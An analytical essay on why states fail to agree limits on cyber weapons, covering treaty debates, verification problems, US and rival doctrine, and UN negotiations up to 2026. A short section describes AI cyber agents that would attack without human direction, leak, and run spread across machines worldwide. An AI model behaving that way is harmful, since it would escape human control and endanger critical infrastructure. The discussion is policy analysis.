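The gap may have narrowed. In its March 2026 strategy, the White House promises to fight restrictions on free speech, but also to expose "destructive propaganda and influence operations, and cultural subversion". Officials in Moscow or Beijing could have written the second promise, though each government would still want to decide for itself whose propaganda counted.

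### Goldsmith's case against a treaty

Goldsmith wrote when the US government seemed to be growing more open to a treaty. In June 2010 Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, had called Russia's proposal "perhaps, the starting point for international debate". Goldsmith thought a treaty would fail for three reasons: the parties' interests did not align, the United States would not make the necessary concessions, and nobody could verify compliance.

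His main example is a proposal by Richard Clarke, a former White House security official, and Robert Knake in their book *Cyber War* (2010). They would ban cyber attacks on civilian targets but leave states free to attack military targets and to spy. The ban would protect America's privately owned networks, which they considered vulnerable, and the exceptions would preserve the country's lead in attacking military systems. They left espionage out of the ban because the United States relies on it heavily, and because a ban on spying would be hard to enforce and other countries might often break it.

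Goldsmith objects that the proposed ban would suit only the United States. Clarke and Knake believed that China's civilian networks were more secure than America's and that its military depended less on such networks, so a ban would give China little extra protection. They also believed that China was placing malicious software in American infrastructure to offset its weaker conventional forces in a war, and a ban would take that option away. The exception for espionage would not attract countries that the NSA spies on and that cannot spy as well in return.

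Goldsmith then narrows the proposal to a ban on attacking banks, where agreement should be easiest. The United States does not attack banks, and every country would suffer if the international banking system collapsed. But China might prefer to keep the threat. It has tight control over its own infrastructure, so it might expect to suffer less than the United States if neither side were bound. Goldsmith explicitly sets verification aside here, so China might decline the treaty even if it could be sure that Washington would comply.

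This is a conjecture about Chinese thinking, and the evidence for it comes mostly from two American authors. It also describes China around 2010. Much of Chinese commerce and administration has since moved online, so a ban on attacking civilian targets should be worth more to Beijing now, though it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it is worth enough for Beijing to accept it.

The second obstacle is that Washington would have to limit its own operations. Goldsmith notes that much of the world saw the United States as a culprit, although American officials spoke of it as a victim. The country had the largest private botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals use for attacks. In a 2010 survey by the security company McAfee, more technology experts at infrastructure firms worried about attacks from the United States than from any other country. No one in Washington had publicly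 named an operation that the government would end in return for restraint by others.

The United States would have given up nothing under Clarke and Knake's proposed ban on attacking banks, and Goldsmith saw this as a flaw. If a rival already knows that a country does not do something, it gains nothing from a promise not to do it and has no reason to reciprocate. He thought this applied to cyber attacks more widely, because adversaries could read in public sources how far legal doubts held the Pentagon back, and were already getting most of the restraint that a treaty would offer them.

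A promise not to attack banks is worth little at first if the state making it already leaves them alone. It can still have some value as insurance, because that state might start attacking them later, and it is worth more when the state's restraint seems less likely to last. American policy has become more openly offensive since 2011, so an American promise that would have been nearly worthless to China then could be a real concession now.

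Some concessions would create burdens at home. One proposal would make each state responsible for attacks launched from its territory, so that governments could no longer blame private hackers. Goldsmith argues that to comply, the United States would have to put sensors throughout its private networks. The sensors would still miss the most sophisticated attacks because they detect only patterns that have already been identified. China could comply far more easily because it already controls its networks extensively.

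Goldsmith's third obstacle is verification. Without it, he thinks, no rational government should give up major capabilities, because it cannot assume that its adversaries will comply. He quotes Stewart Baker, a former homeland security official, who expected Pentagon lawyers to agonise over the wording of a treaty that other countries would ignore. But fear of non-reciprocity explains only part of the American refusal Goldsmith describes. He says Washington would not give up offensive weapons "in the absence of significant verification mechanisms", but he attaches no such condition to its refusal to give up the NSA's spying tools.

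He adds that even if all states stood to gain from cooperating and could watch each other perfectly, they could still fail to cooperate because they would have to agree on what counts as cooperation. Two states that promise to avoid "hostile activity" will disagree about what the term means, even when each sees exactly what the other is doing. His example is the Council of Europe's 2001 Cybercrime Convention. Its drafters reached agreement by defining computer crimes vaguely, and the United States still attached more than half a dozen reservations and declarations. When he wrote, few countries outside Europe had ratified the convention. Its membership later passed fifty, so those few ratifications now seem weaker evidence for his argument, although Russia has stayed out.

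### Current doctrine and posture

The United States is the most open of the major powers about wanting offensive capabilities. Under a secret 2012 directive, President Obama allowed offensive cyber operations only after several agencies had reviewed them. In August 2018 President Trump let the military launch them with what seemed to Valeriano and Jensen to be little consultation. By then US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, had published a vision of "persistent action", which meant operating continually inside adversaries' networks and countering attacks near their source. Trump had earlier worried that cyber operations would get him into a war, according to the journalist Bob Woodward.

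In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promised to use the "full suite" of defensive and offensive operations and to defeat adversaries before they break into American networks. It also credited American cyber operators with supporting the attack on Iran's nuclear sites and with blinding adversaries during the operation to seize Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. In both cases cyber operations supported conventional force, and a rival's promise to give up its own cyber weapons would not replace that support. The strategy does not offer mutual limits. Its only commitment on international norms is to use American diplomacy, commerce and operations to ensure that they "reflect our values".

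Little of this is specific to one administration. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that each of the strategy's six parts mirrors earlier government policy. Demand within the armed forces is also strong. Otto's *Pentagon cyber chief* (2026) reported that Katie Sutton, who holds that post, said in September 2026 that the Pentagon receives far more requests for cyber operations than its forces can carry out. The same month, DiMolfetta's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) reported that officials had previewed a new military strategy that emphasises offence. Requests from commanders do not prove that the operations work, but they suggest that a ban would meet resistance from people who had never thought much about reciprocity.

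Trump's memorandum of 12 August 2026 opened some of this work to private American companies that pass government vetting. They may spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their systems. Officials from the Justice and Homeland Security Departments must approve every operation in writing, and cannot approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone or to amount to a use of force. The memorandum concerns criminals and does not set rules for military operations against other states, so Baldoni's description of it as America's "new cyber rules of engagement" could mislead.

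Foreign governments may still distrust the line the United States draws between criminals and states. The White House excluded groups that belong to a foreign government or work wholly under its direction, but it told officials to assume a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A gang that sometimes works for a foreign intelligence service could therefore be a target. Harding (2026), in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, reads the memorandum as a signal to adversaries that the United States is taking a tougher stance, though she thinks much depends on how officials carry it out.

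In *A French Perspective on the Trump Administration's New Plan for Cyber Operations*, Roussey (2026) writes that private "hack-backs", in which companies break into the systems of those who attack them, are unacceptable from the French point of view and that the international community should not allow them. This is a commentator's account, not a statement of French military doctrine, and it objects only to who does the hacking. France, a middle power, has been developing offensive cyber weapons of its own, and a government can consistently oppose private hacking while wanting to keep such weapons for the state.

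China and Russia say much less about their offensive forces, so outsiders have to judge their posture largely from their actions. China began including network attacks in its military exercises in 2005, mainly as first strikes on enemy networks, and later acknowledged that it had purely offensive units. Valeriano and Jensen describe China answering American tariffs and naval patrols with more cyber activity against military networks, and Russia answering Western sanctions by infiltrating targets that ranged from sports federations to the international chemical weapons inspectorate. In those cases, both states used cyber weapons to respond to economic or naval pressure, which an American promise to give up such weapons would not have removed.

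### Does offence achieve much?

States would lose little if the weapons did not work very well. Valeriano and Jensen tested this with a dataset of 272 publicly documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. They sorted the operations into disruption, such as overloading a website; espionage; and degradation, which damages or destroys part of the target's networks. Only about 15 percent of the operations were degradation.

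Only 11 of the 272 operations, or 4 percent, seem to have produced even a temporary political concession. Most of the 11 were long American counterespionage efforts, usually against China or Russia. In all 11, the attacker also used other means, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats. The operations also provoked little retaliation. The target replied with a cyber operation within a year in 89 cases, about a third. Of those replies, 54 were low in severity, and 25 of the other 35 were American responses to repeated Russian and Chinese operations.

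Valeriano and Jensen conclude that the United States should hold back, and they recommend better defences, more intelligence sharing with allies, and limited operations that avoid escalation. They warn that pre-emptive attacks would win few concessions and could frighten rivals into ending the restraint that both sides had shown. Their case does not depend on reciprocity, because a state that gains little by attacking can sensibly hold back whether or not its rival does. But they would have the United States keep its cyber weapons and use them sparingly, and their advice includes counterattacks on intruders.

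Cyber Command argued in its 2018 vision that Russia and China were using operations below the level of war to shift the balance of power, and that American restraint had let them do it. It expected that operating inside their networks would force them to spend more on defence and leave them less for attack. This argument drew on an older belief that the attacker has the advantage. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defence, wrote in 2010 that in cyberspace "the offense has the upper hand" (quoted in Good Authority). If Lynn was right, a state that gave up offence would have to rely on the weaker part of its cyber forces. Valeriano and Jensen, however, think that defence, helped by deception, is stronger than offence.

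The 4 percent figure also captures only part of the value of cyber operations. It counts concessions, meaning changes in the other government's behaviour, which many operations do not seek. Spies want information, and the makers of Stuxnet wanted to break centrifuges. The data may omit secret operations that succeeded, and they end two years before the American change of policy, so they cannot show whether persistent action works. They are still strong evidence against the idea that states can coerce each other with cyber attacks alone.

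If cyber weapons have little coercive power, a state loses little by giving them up but also gains little when its rival does the same, so their weakness does not make a treaty more attractive.

States might still want to keep the weapons as a deterrent. Craig tested for this effect and found that greater cyber capabilities went with more attacks between rivals, not fewer. This does not prove that the capabilities cause the attacks. He also found that external threats and rivalry drive states to acquire them, and a state with bitter enemies is likely both to arm more and to fight more. But his results do not support a government's claim that its arsenal deters attacks.

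### Could a treaty deter better than the weapons do?

Supporters of a binding convention argue that it would strengthen deterrence. In their view, threats to retaliate with cyber weapons are weak because the weapons have to stay secret and the attacker may be hard to identify in time. A treaty could help by restricting the use of cyber weapons, for instance against civilian targets, without restricting possession. Governments would then know in advance which attacks would bring a response.

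The convention would set up a joint body to identify who was responsible for an attack. Its supporters model this body on the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network, which has 337 planned stations and shares their data with all members. Once the body had identified the attacker, members could jointly authorise sanctions or other penalties. This would be slow, but supporters consider that an advantage because an accused state would have time to prove its innocence or pay compensation. Delayed punishment can still deter an attacker who expects it to come. Members would also get help with their defences, so that fewer attacks succeeded.

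Goldsmith doubted that powerful states would let an international body search their domestic networks. Even Clarke and Knake, who had proposed such inspection teams and monitoring equipment, did not expect them to provide high confidence. A government that knows who attacked it may also withhold its evidence to avoid exposing its own spying. Supporters answer that major attacks leave few plausible suspects and that investigators can usually identify the culprit given enough time and money.

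A convention that worked as planned might deter attacks on its members, but it would not replace the other uses of cyber weapons, such as giving Iran a counterweight to American air power or giving American commanders a way to blind air defences. Members would also need other countries' consent to retaliate, which a strong state could regard as a further loss. The convention's supporters would offer members technical help and money to rebuild after an attack. This aid would matter most to countries that cannot afford good defences, and least to the major powers whose weapons are the main reason for having a treaty.

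Supporters of limits accept that the main obstacle may be powerful states, mostly Western, that want to exploit their current lead. They argue that the lead will not last and that the United States should trade it for rules while it can. They point out that in the 1950s and 1960s the United States offered self-restraint and civilian nuclear technology to persuade most other states to accept an order in which only a few had nuclear weapons. But most of those other states did not yet have nuclear weapons to give up. If Lewis's estimate that perhaps fifty countries have offensive cyber capabilities is roughly right, a similar bargain over cyber weapons would come after the weapons had spread much further.

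## Why is it hard to tell whether a rival is complying?

A government willing to give up cyber weapons if its rival does the same needs a way to check whether the rival has done so. In principle, a state can prove that it isn't arming by letting foreign inspectors go wherever they like, and inspections cost very little compared with an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, therefore doubt that fear of secret cheating alone can explain why states so seldom agree to limits. They argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors see too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

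### What inspection gives away

Their model has two states in a dispute. One might arm in secret. The other watches for this and can respond by going to war or arming too. In a deal, the watching state makes concessions and the first state stays unarmed, which saves both of them the cost of arming and fighting. (The main results still hold when both states can arm.)

The deal survives only if cheating doesn't pay. Let k be the cost of one period of secret arming and a the chance that it succeeds in that period. Let G be what the cheat gains from having the new weapons instead of being caught, and S the total that the two states save by having a deal. As before, q is the chance of detection in a period and d is the weight on the next period. Cheating doesn't pay if

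d × [a + q(1 − a)] × S ≥ d × a × G − k

The right side is the expected profit from one period of cheating, and the left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose. The watching state can offer up to S as a reward for compliance, and it withdraws the reward if it detects the arming or if the new weapons appear.

Suppose the disputed issues are worth 10 to the two states together over time, and d is 0.9. Each period of secret arming costs 0.1 and has a one-in-ten chance of success, so a state that kept trying until it succeeded would spend about 0.53 on average. If the watching state would otherwise tolerate the arming, a deal saves this amount, so S is 0.53. If G is 4, the watching state needs about an even chance of detecting the arming in each period.

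Spies and satellites may detect cheating well enough to deter it. If they don't, the state being watched has to admit inspectors, and what they learn may help the watching state win a war. Suppose the inspected state could expect a payoff of 3 from a war now and 7 from a war fought after it had armed, while the watching state could expect 5 from a war without inspections. The deal holds if inspections raise that 5 to 6. If they raise it to 7, the inspected state will refuse them, because the watching state would rather use what it learned to fight than keep the agreement. The limit in this example is about 6.7. When inspections are needed, an agreement is possible only if they can be thorough enough to deter cheating without raising the watching state's payoff from war above that limit.

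The model in Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, and monitoring would never have to be perfect. Fear of cheating therefore blocks an agreement only when inspections would be dangerous. A state may also refuse inspection even when it has no secret arming to hide. The paper's appendix describes a state that stays closed even though everyone already knows it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a conflict.

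In the model, weapons matter only for the dispute between these two states, so the model does not cover a state that wants cyber weapons for other reasons.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations, including those with Iraq. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it could not convince the United States that it had. American intelligence had missed much of the nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, so only very intrusive inspections would have reassured Washington. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes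 also ran his personal security. Nearly all of Iraq's obstruction took place at such sites. In recordings captured later, Saddam and his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without this trade-off. That goes further than their evidence, because it depends on the weapons being the only reason Washington wanted Saddam gone.

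Between the world wars, the great powers signed treaties at Washington and London that limited large warships but did not provide for inspection. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. Armies and air forces were harder to watch, because a state could call up conscripts and convert civilian aircraft quickly. Inspections had worked in Germany after 1919, but Britain would not accept them at home. Britain's stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and ministers feared that if France found out, the French would stop believing Britain's promise to defend them.

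During the Cold War, the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when satellites could count them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was harder to agree because the missiles it covered were on mobile launchers. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". American officials later realised they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and factory processes. In the second round, they proposed intrusive inspections at a single production plant, with a sensor to identify banned missiles as they left. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and the two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

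These cases are strong evidence that governments worry about what inspectors will learn. The Cold War case is weaker evidence that this worry decides the outcome, because relations between the superpowers were improving by 1987, and governments that fear each other less will also judge inspections less dangerous.

### Where cyber tools fall

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two factors make this problem worse for some technologies than for others. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors will see. The table gives examples from their study of 24 weapons technologies.

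| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: several treaties | Warships and combat aircraft: treaties that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953: almost no agreements |

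Vaynman and Volpe place cyber weapons in the bottom right of the table, which they call the "dead zone", for the whole period from 1969 to 2020. Defenders test their own networks with the same tools attackers use, so the tools reveal little about their owner's purpose. These tools run on ordinary computers, which armed forces use for nearly everything. An inspector searching a military network for banned software could also learn how the force moves its supplies and sends its orders.

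A technology can move from one part of the table to another. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flights and nuclear missiles. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change did much to make the limits of the 1970s possible, whereas Coe and Vaynman attribute those limits to better satellites. Satellites themselves moved in the opposite direction on the table. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 included no procedure for checking that orbiting satellites carried no nuclear weapons, because American officials thought their own intelligence could do it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons later failed three times, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

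Only five technologies fall in the dead zone, and states may have had other reasons for not limiting them. One of the five, biotechnology, is covered by the Biological Weapons Convention. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the convention has no formal verification and that states have notoriously violated it. States still signed it, and they could have accepted the same risk with a ban on cyber weapons if they had wanted one badly enough, so the difficulty of checking compliance cannot be the whole reason no such ban exists.

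### Counting missiles and counting code

New START, which has now expired, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed launchers each. Treaties like it depend on objects that are large, slow to build and hard to move unseen. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) reports that past treaties could monitor missiles and bombers but could not adequately monitor warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a device that experts built for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It distinguished types of missile by the neutrons they gave off, so inspectors could identify a missile without opening it.

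The US National Academies' *Alternative Futures*, a chapter of a 2009 study of cyberattack, concluded that nobody could meaningfully verify a ban on acquiring the means of cyberattack. Ordinary shops sell the hardware, much of the knowledge is on the internet, and anyone can copy the code. A team that attacks networks is also smaller than the organisation needed to defend them on a large scale, so a government could easily hide the attackers among the defenders. Inspectors can watch a crew cut up a missile, but watching someone delete a program doesn't show them whether other copies exist.

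Because software can be copied, states also can't use the compromise that made nuclear limits easier to check, which was to cap the number of weapons instead of banning them. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden warheads matter less to a state that already faces a hundred. With software, one hidden copy is as useful as a thousand, so a cap on copies would not constrain a state. A limit on possession would have to ban certain programs, and bans need the closest monitoring.

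Borghard and Lonergan list measuring strength among four obstacles to cyber arms control, and suggest that an observer could judge the skill of a country's hackers more easily than count their weapons. But a treaty can hardly limit skill, especially when many of the skilled people work for private companies. Another of the four obstacles is predicting effects, which is difficult because attackers' techniques change with little warning. New nuclear weapons, by contrast, took years to develop, and rivals could often learn of them in time to adjust a treaty. The National Academies describe a related problem, in which a technology is at first too undeveloped to regulate and then suddenly becomes too valuable for states to give up.

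Monitoring is the third obstacle, and here Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is extreme. Programmers can write malicious software almost anywhere, so inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, and they would learn how to break into those networks. Inspecting missiles puts other secrets at risk, but inspecting a cyber weapon can also make the weapon useless, because the inspectors' government can patch the flaw it exploits.

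The nuclear test-ban talks show how hard agreement can be even when the instruments work fairly well. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a seismologist, as Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative*. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not the underground tests that required inspectors. Negotiators on cyber weapons would also have to decide how much doubt to accept, but without an instrument comparable to the seismograph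 to reduce it.

### When checking looks like attacking

States that refuse inspectors can still spy on each other, for example with satellites, which take photographs from orbit without touching anything. The first treaties on long-range missiles relied on such spying. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that many arms control agreements forbid parties from interfering with each other's technical means of verification.

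To learn what software a rival has, a state would usually have to break into the rival's networks. Borghard and Lonergan argue that the rival could not tell whether the intruder had come to check compliance, steal unrelated secrets or prepare an attack. The rival might fear the worst and retaliate, so verifying the agreement could cause the kind of crisis it was supposed to prevent.

The Cold War rule against interfering with a rival's monitoring would not help. Applied to computer networks, it would require each government to leave foreign hackers alone once it had found them, on the assurance that they were only looking, and no security service could accept that. Spying also gives less warning of a cyber attack than it did of a missile launch. *Keep Dreaming* (Burgers and Robinson, 2018) notes that there is no digital equivalent of a silo's hatch, which opens shortly before a launch.

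### Attribution and late punishment

If states limited only the use of cyber weapons, nobody could check in advance that they would comply, but a breach would usually do visible damage. The victim would then have to establish who was responsible, and early guesses can be badly wrong. When intruders broke into American government computers during the Clinton presidency, officials suspected Iraq, and according to Richard Clarke they did so for days. Burgers and Robinson report that the culprits were four teenagers, two of them American. A capable attacker can also deliberately imitate another group's methods.

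Attribution has improved a good deal since Goldsmith wrote in 2011. In 2014 the United States charged five named Chinese officers with hacking American companies. In 2018 it joined Britain and other allies in blaming the Russian military for NotPetya, a destructive program that had spread from Ukraine the year before. Borghard and Lonergan agree that governments have become better at attribution, but add that some are much better than others, and that a victim must also persuade the other parties to the treaty that its attribution is correct.

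These advances help verify limits on use but do almost nothing to verify limits on possession, because a weapon sitting unused on a rival's server has produced no attack for investigators to study.

Delay also weakens enforcement, the last of the four obstacles. The public accusation over NotPetya came about eight months after the attack. The earlier calculation of a low detection threshold assumed that punishment would begin in the next period, and a cheat who expects it later has less to fear. The victim may also lack access to a suitable target when it wants to respond in kind. It could use sanctions or military pressure instead, but Borghard and Lonergan think it would be hard to choose a proportionate physical response to purely virtual damage.

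Private hackers make compliance even harder to judge. A government might keep its promise not to attack power grids while patriotic volunteers on its territory attack them. The National Academies imagine two countries at war, each using its police to stop its own citizens from joining the fight online.

### Do democracies stay bound after rivals cheat?

Some critics of arms control fear unequal compliance more than mutual cheating. According to the National Academies, these critics believe that the United States keeps both the letter and the spirit of its agreements, while its adversaries are likely to cheat if nobody can check. A government that believes this would expect to disarm alone if it signed a limit that couldn't be verified.

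Dodge (2026) argues in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, that elected leaders play down violations of arms control agreements because they have staked their reputations on them and do not want to tell voters that an agreement has made them less safe. Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles from the day it was signed in 1919, and Japan later built well beyond the naval limits and faced little penalty. The United States, by contrast, has carried out no nuclear tests since the 1990s, in line with a test-ban treaty that its own Senate rejected, and Dodge thinks it has lost much of its skill in designing and producing warheads as a result.

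Some of the American record also counts against her argument. The United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, which suggests that it can leave agreements it finds inconvenient. In 2023 it took countermeasures within months of Russia suspending New START. The test ban is a poor example of being trapped by a treaty, since it has never entered into force and a president could abandon the policy of observing it. The United States also did not respect the spirit of the inspections in Iraq when the CIA used them against Saddam. Authoritarian states, for their part, sometimes comply. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the intermediate-range treaty.

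The United States could have good reason to fear unequal monitoring even if it were no more honest than its rivals, because open societies are easier to watch. Coe and Vaynman found that this was why the United States pressed for inspections during the Cold War and the Soviet Union resisted them. A journalist or a congressional committee might expose a secret American cyber programme, but Washington could not count on anyone in Moscow or Beijing to expose a Russian or Chinese one. Democracies do leave agreements that a rival is breaking, but they can be slow about it. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and it left only in 2019.

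### Schemes for checking without revealing

Coe and Vaynman accept that in principle the trade-off would disappear if a neutral inspector saw everything and reported only whether a state was complying. But both sides would have to believe that the inspector was impartial and that the other side had no agents on the staff, and what happened in Iraq gives them reason to suspect that there would be agents.

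Cryptography might make the neutral party unnecessary. In *ExTRUST*, Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023) propose a way for states to identify the software flaws their stockpiles have in common without revealing the rest. They note that a government that keeps a flaw secret also leaves its own computers exposed. If a rival knows the same flaw, the secret is less useful, because the rival may have protected itself, and the government has more reason to tell the supplier so the flaw can be repaired.

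Each state first describes every flaw in a standard form that gives the type of weakness, the affected product and the vulnerable function in the code. Two states that have found the same flaw independently should then produce the same description. In a first prototype, each state converted its descriptions into hashes, scrambled strings that nobody can directly reverse, and put them in a shared record. This was not secure, because there were few enough possible descriptions for a state to generate them in bulk, hash them and look for matches in its own copy of the record unnoticed.

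The second version uses secure multi-party computation, a technique that lets several parties compute a joint result while keeping their inputs secret. Each state learns which of its flaws at least one other participant also holds, but not who holds them. States add dummy entries so that nobody can tell how many flaws they have. The design is meant to protect an honest state even if all the others collude.

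The scheme proposed by Reinhold and colleagues meets the security requirement unusually well but does much less for transparency. It cannot show that a state has entered all the flaws it knows about, and a state would probably hold back the ones it valued most. It also does nothing about flaws that only one state has found. Reinhold and colleagues present it as a way to reduce stockpiles, which it might do, and that could still be worthwhile. In 2017, criminals and states used EternalBlue, a leaked NSA attack tool. Earlier disclosure of the flaw it exploited would have given everyone more time to repair it.

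*Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (Reinhold, 2023) proposes a related system that would help a state show plausibly that it had no part in an attack. This could calm a crisis when the wrong country is suspected. An innocent state would have a reason to use the system, even though no state has a reason to declare its best weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe would largely give up on checking capabilities in the dead zone and have states regulate behaviour instead, since others can observe the effects of an attack. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage is done.

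### Autonomous attack tools

Artificial intelligence is likely to make checking harder. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) consider AI systems that would plan and carry out attacks without human direction. They doubt that a ban would work, partly because code spreads more easily than nuclear material. In 2016 and 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, and criminals were soon using them. An AI system built for attacks could leak in the same way, and whoever obtained the trained model might be able to rebuild the rest of the system around it.

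Such an agent would also give its owner less reason to stockpile flaws if it could find new ones whenever the owner needed them. A scheme like ExTRUST would then have little to compare. An inspector could not easily classify the agent as offensive or defensive, because the same model can find flaws for an attacker to exploit or a defender to repair.

Unlike ordinary malware, the most capable AI models require large numbers of specialised chips to train, in data centres that are hard to hide. Daley thinks inspectors could monitor these chips with moderate success, for instance through records of how a data centre has used them. But inspectors would learn only about the training of large models in general. A finished agent is a file that its owner can copy, and Dubber and Lazar expect that one could eventually run in pieces on machines around the world.

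Inspectors would also have AI, which would help them find violations in the records they collect. Daley warns that the same analysis would let them infer more of the secrets those records were not supposed to reveal, so a state that had agreed to share a set of data might later decide that sharing it had become too risky.

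## What positions have governments taken on cyber rules at the United Nations?

United Nations debates are the main public record of why governments want or refuse limits on cyber weapons, though the UN cannot make a state give up these weapons. Russia and China ask for a binding treaty, the United States and its allies refuse one, and many other states have backed proposals from both sides. The governments that refuse seldom argue that their rivals would cheat and more often say that existing law is enough.

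### From banning weapons to voluntary norms

In September 1998 the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, wrote to the UN Secretary-General about "information weapons", which he thought might have effects comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction. He attached a draft resolution asking states whether to ban the most dangerous information weapons. Other governments would not go that far, and that December the General Assembly adopted resolution 53/70 without a vote, asking only for views on principles that would make information systems more secure and help to fight terrorism and crime. *The Dark Future of International Cybersecurity Regulation* (Glennon, 2013) calls the international enthusiasm for Russia's proposal "muted".

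The United States said in 1999 that it was too early to draft general principles. In 2004 it said that a convention on military uses of cyber technology was unnecessary because the law of armed conflict already governed them. That argument is still the core of its position.

For the next two decades, groups of governmental experts did most of the work. According to Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, each group had 15 to 20 people, nominated by governments, who studied the subject behind closed doors for a couple of years and reported only if all of them agreed. The first group, which met in 2004 and 2005, failed to agree. Later groups produced reports in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021. In 2013, American, Russian and Chinese experts all accepted that international law applies to what states do with computers.

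In September 2011, Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the General Assembly a code of conduct that states could join voluntarily. Members would promise not to use networks for hostile acts or aggression and not to spread information weapons. They would also help one another curb information that incited terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermined another country's stability. In January 2015, the four governments, joined by Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, sent a revised version without the promise about information weapons. They never put either version to a vote.

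The experts' report later that year was much more successful, and the General Assembly endorsed it by consensus. In eleven norms, the experts called for the protection of critical infrastructure and emergency teams, and asked states not to act through proxies or let others use their territory for malicious operations. They also asked states to try to prevent the spread of malicious tools, but did not ask them to give up their own.

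### The split of 2017 and 2018

A larger group of 25 experts tried to go further and failed in June 2017. They disagreed about existing law, not about a new treaty. The draft report would have addressed self-defence, the law of armed conflict, and countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that a victim state may take to make a wrongdoer stop. Cuba's expert objected that this would legitimise turning cyberspace into a theatre of war. The American expert, Michele Markoff, said those who refused to discuss these rules seemed to believe their states could act in cyberspace without limits.

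In 2018 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions, one proposed by Russia and the other by the United States. The Russian resolution created an open-ended working group, which any member state could join, and listed thirteen rules, most of them adapted from the experts' reports. The American resolution set up another small group of experts. The two groups discussed nearly the same subject for two years, and both reached consensus in 2021. That autumn the United States and Russia jointly sponsored a resolution welcoming the results. By then Russia had secured a second working group, to run until 2025.

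### The 2025 report and the permanent mechanism

The second working group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. Delegations argued about wording until the end, including a draft line that states should use information technology for "exclusively peaceful purposes". According to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session*, the United States, Canada and Australia opposed this line, arguing that states already use the technology in armed conflicts and that humanitarian law should regulate that use. The adopted text, which Meyer quotes, leaves military use open. In it, the members note that a number of states are developing military capabilities and call on all states to promote peaceful uses.

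Digital Watch records that France, the United States, Estonia and New Zealand also wanted to delete paragraphs that emphasised the development of new norms. Many delegations complained that the drafters had removed references to humanitarian law, which most states supported, but had kept a minority's proposals for new conventions.

The report's main result was a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. Its mandate includes studying whether international law has gaps and, "if appropriate", drafting further binding obligations. Every decision requires consensus. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that this gives each state a veto in practice, and that states remain as divided over a treaty in the new body as they were before.

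At the organisational session in March 2026, delegates could not agree on an agenda because Iran and Russia wanted wording that followed the mandate more exactly (Digital Watch, *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*). They adopted one for 2026 and 2027 when the first full session opened in July. They also argued about admitting outside organisations. Objections from eight states, which did not have to give reasons, kept out 50 of the 92 companies, universities and other organisations that applied to attend.

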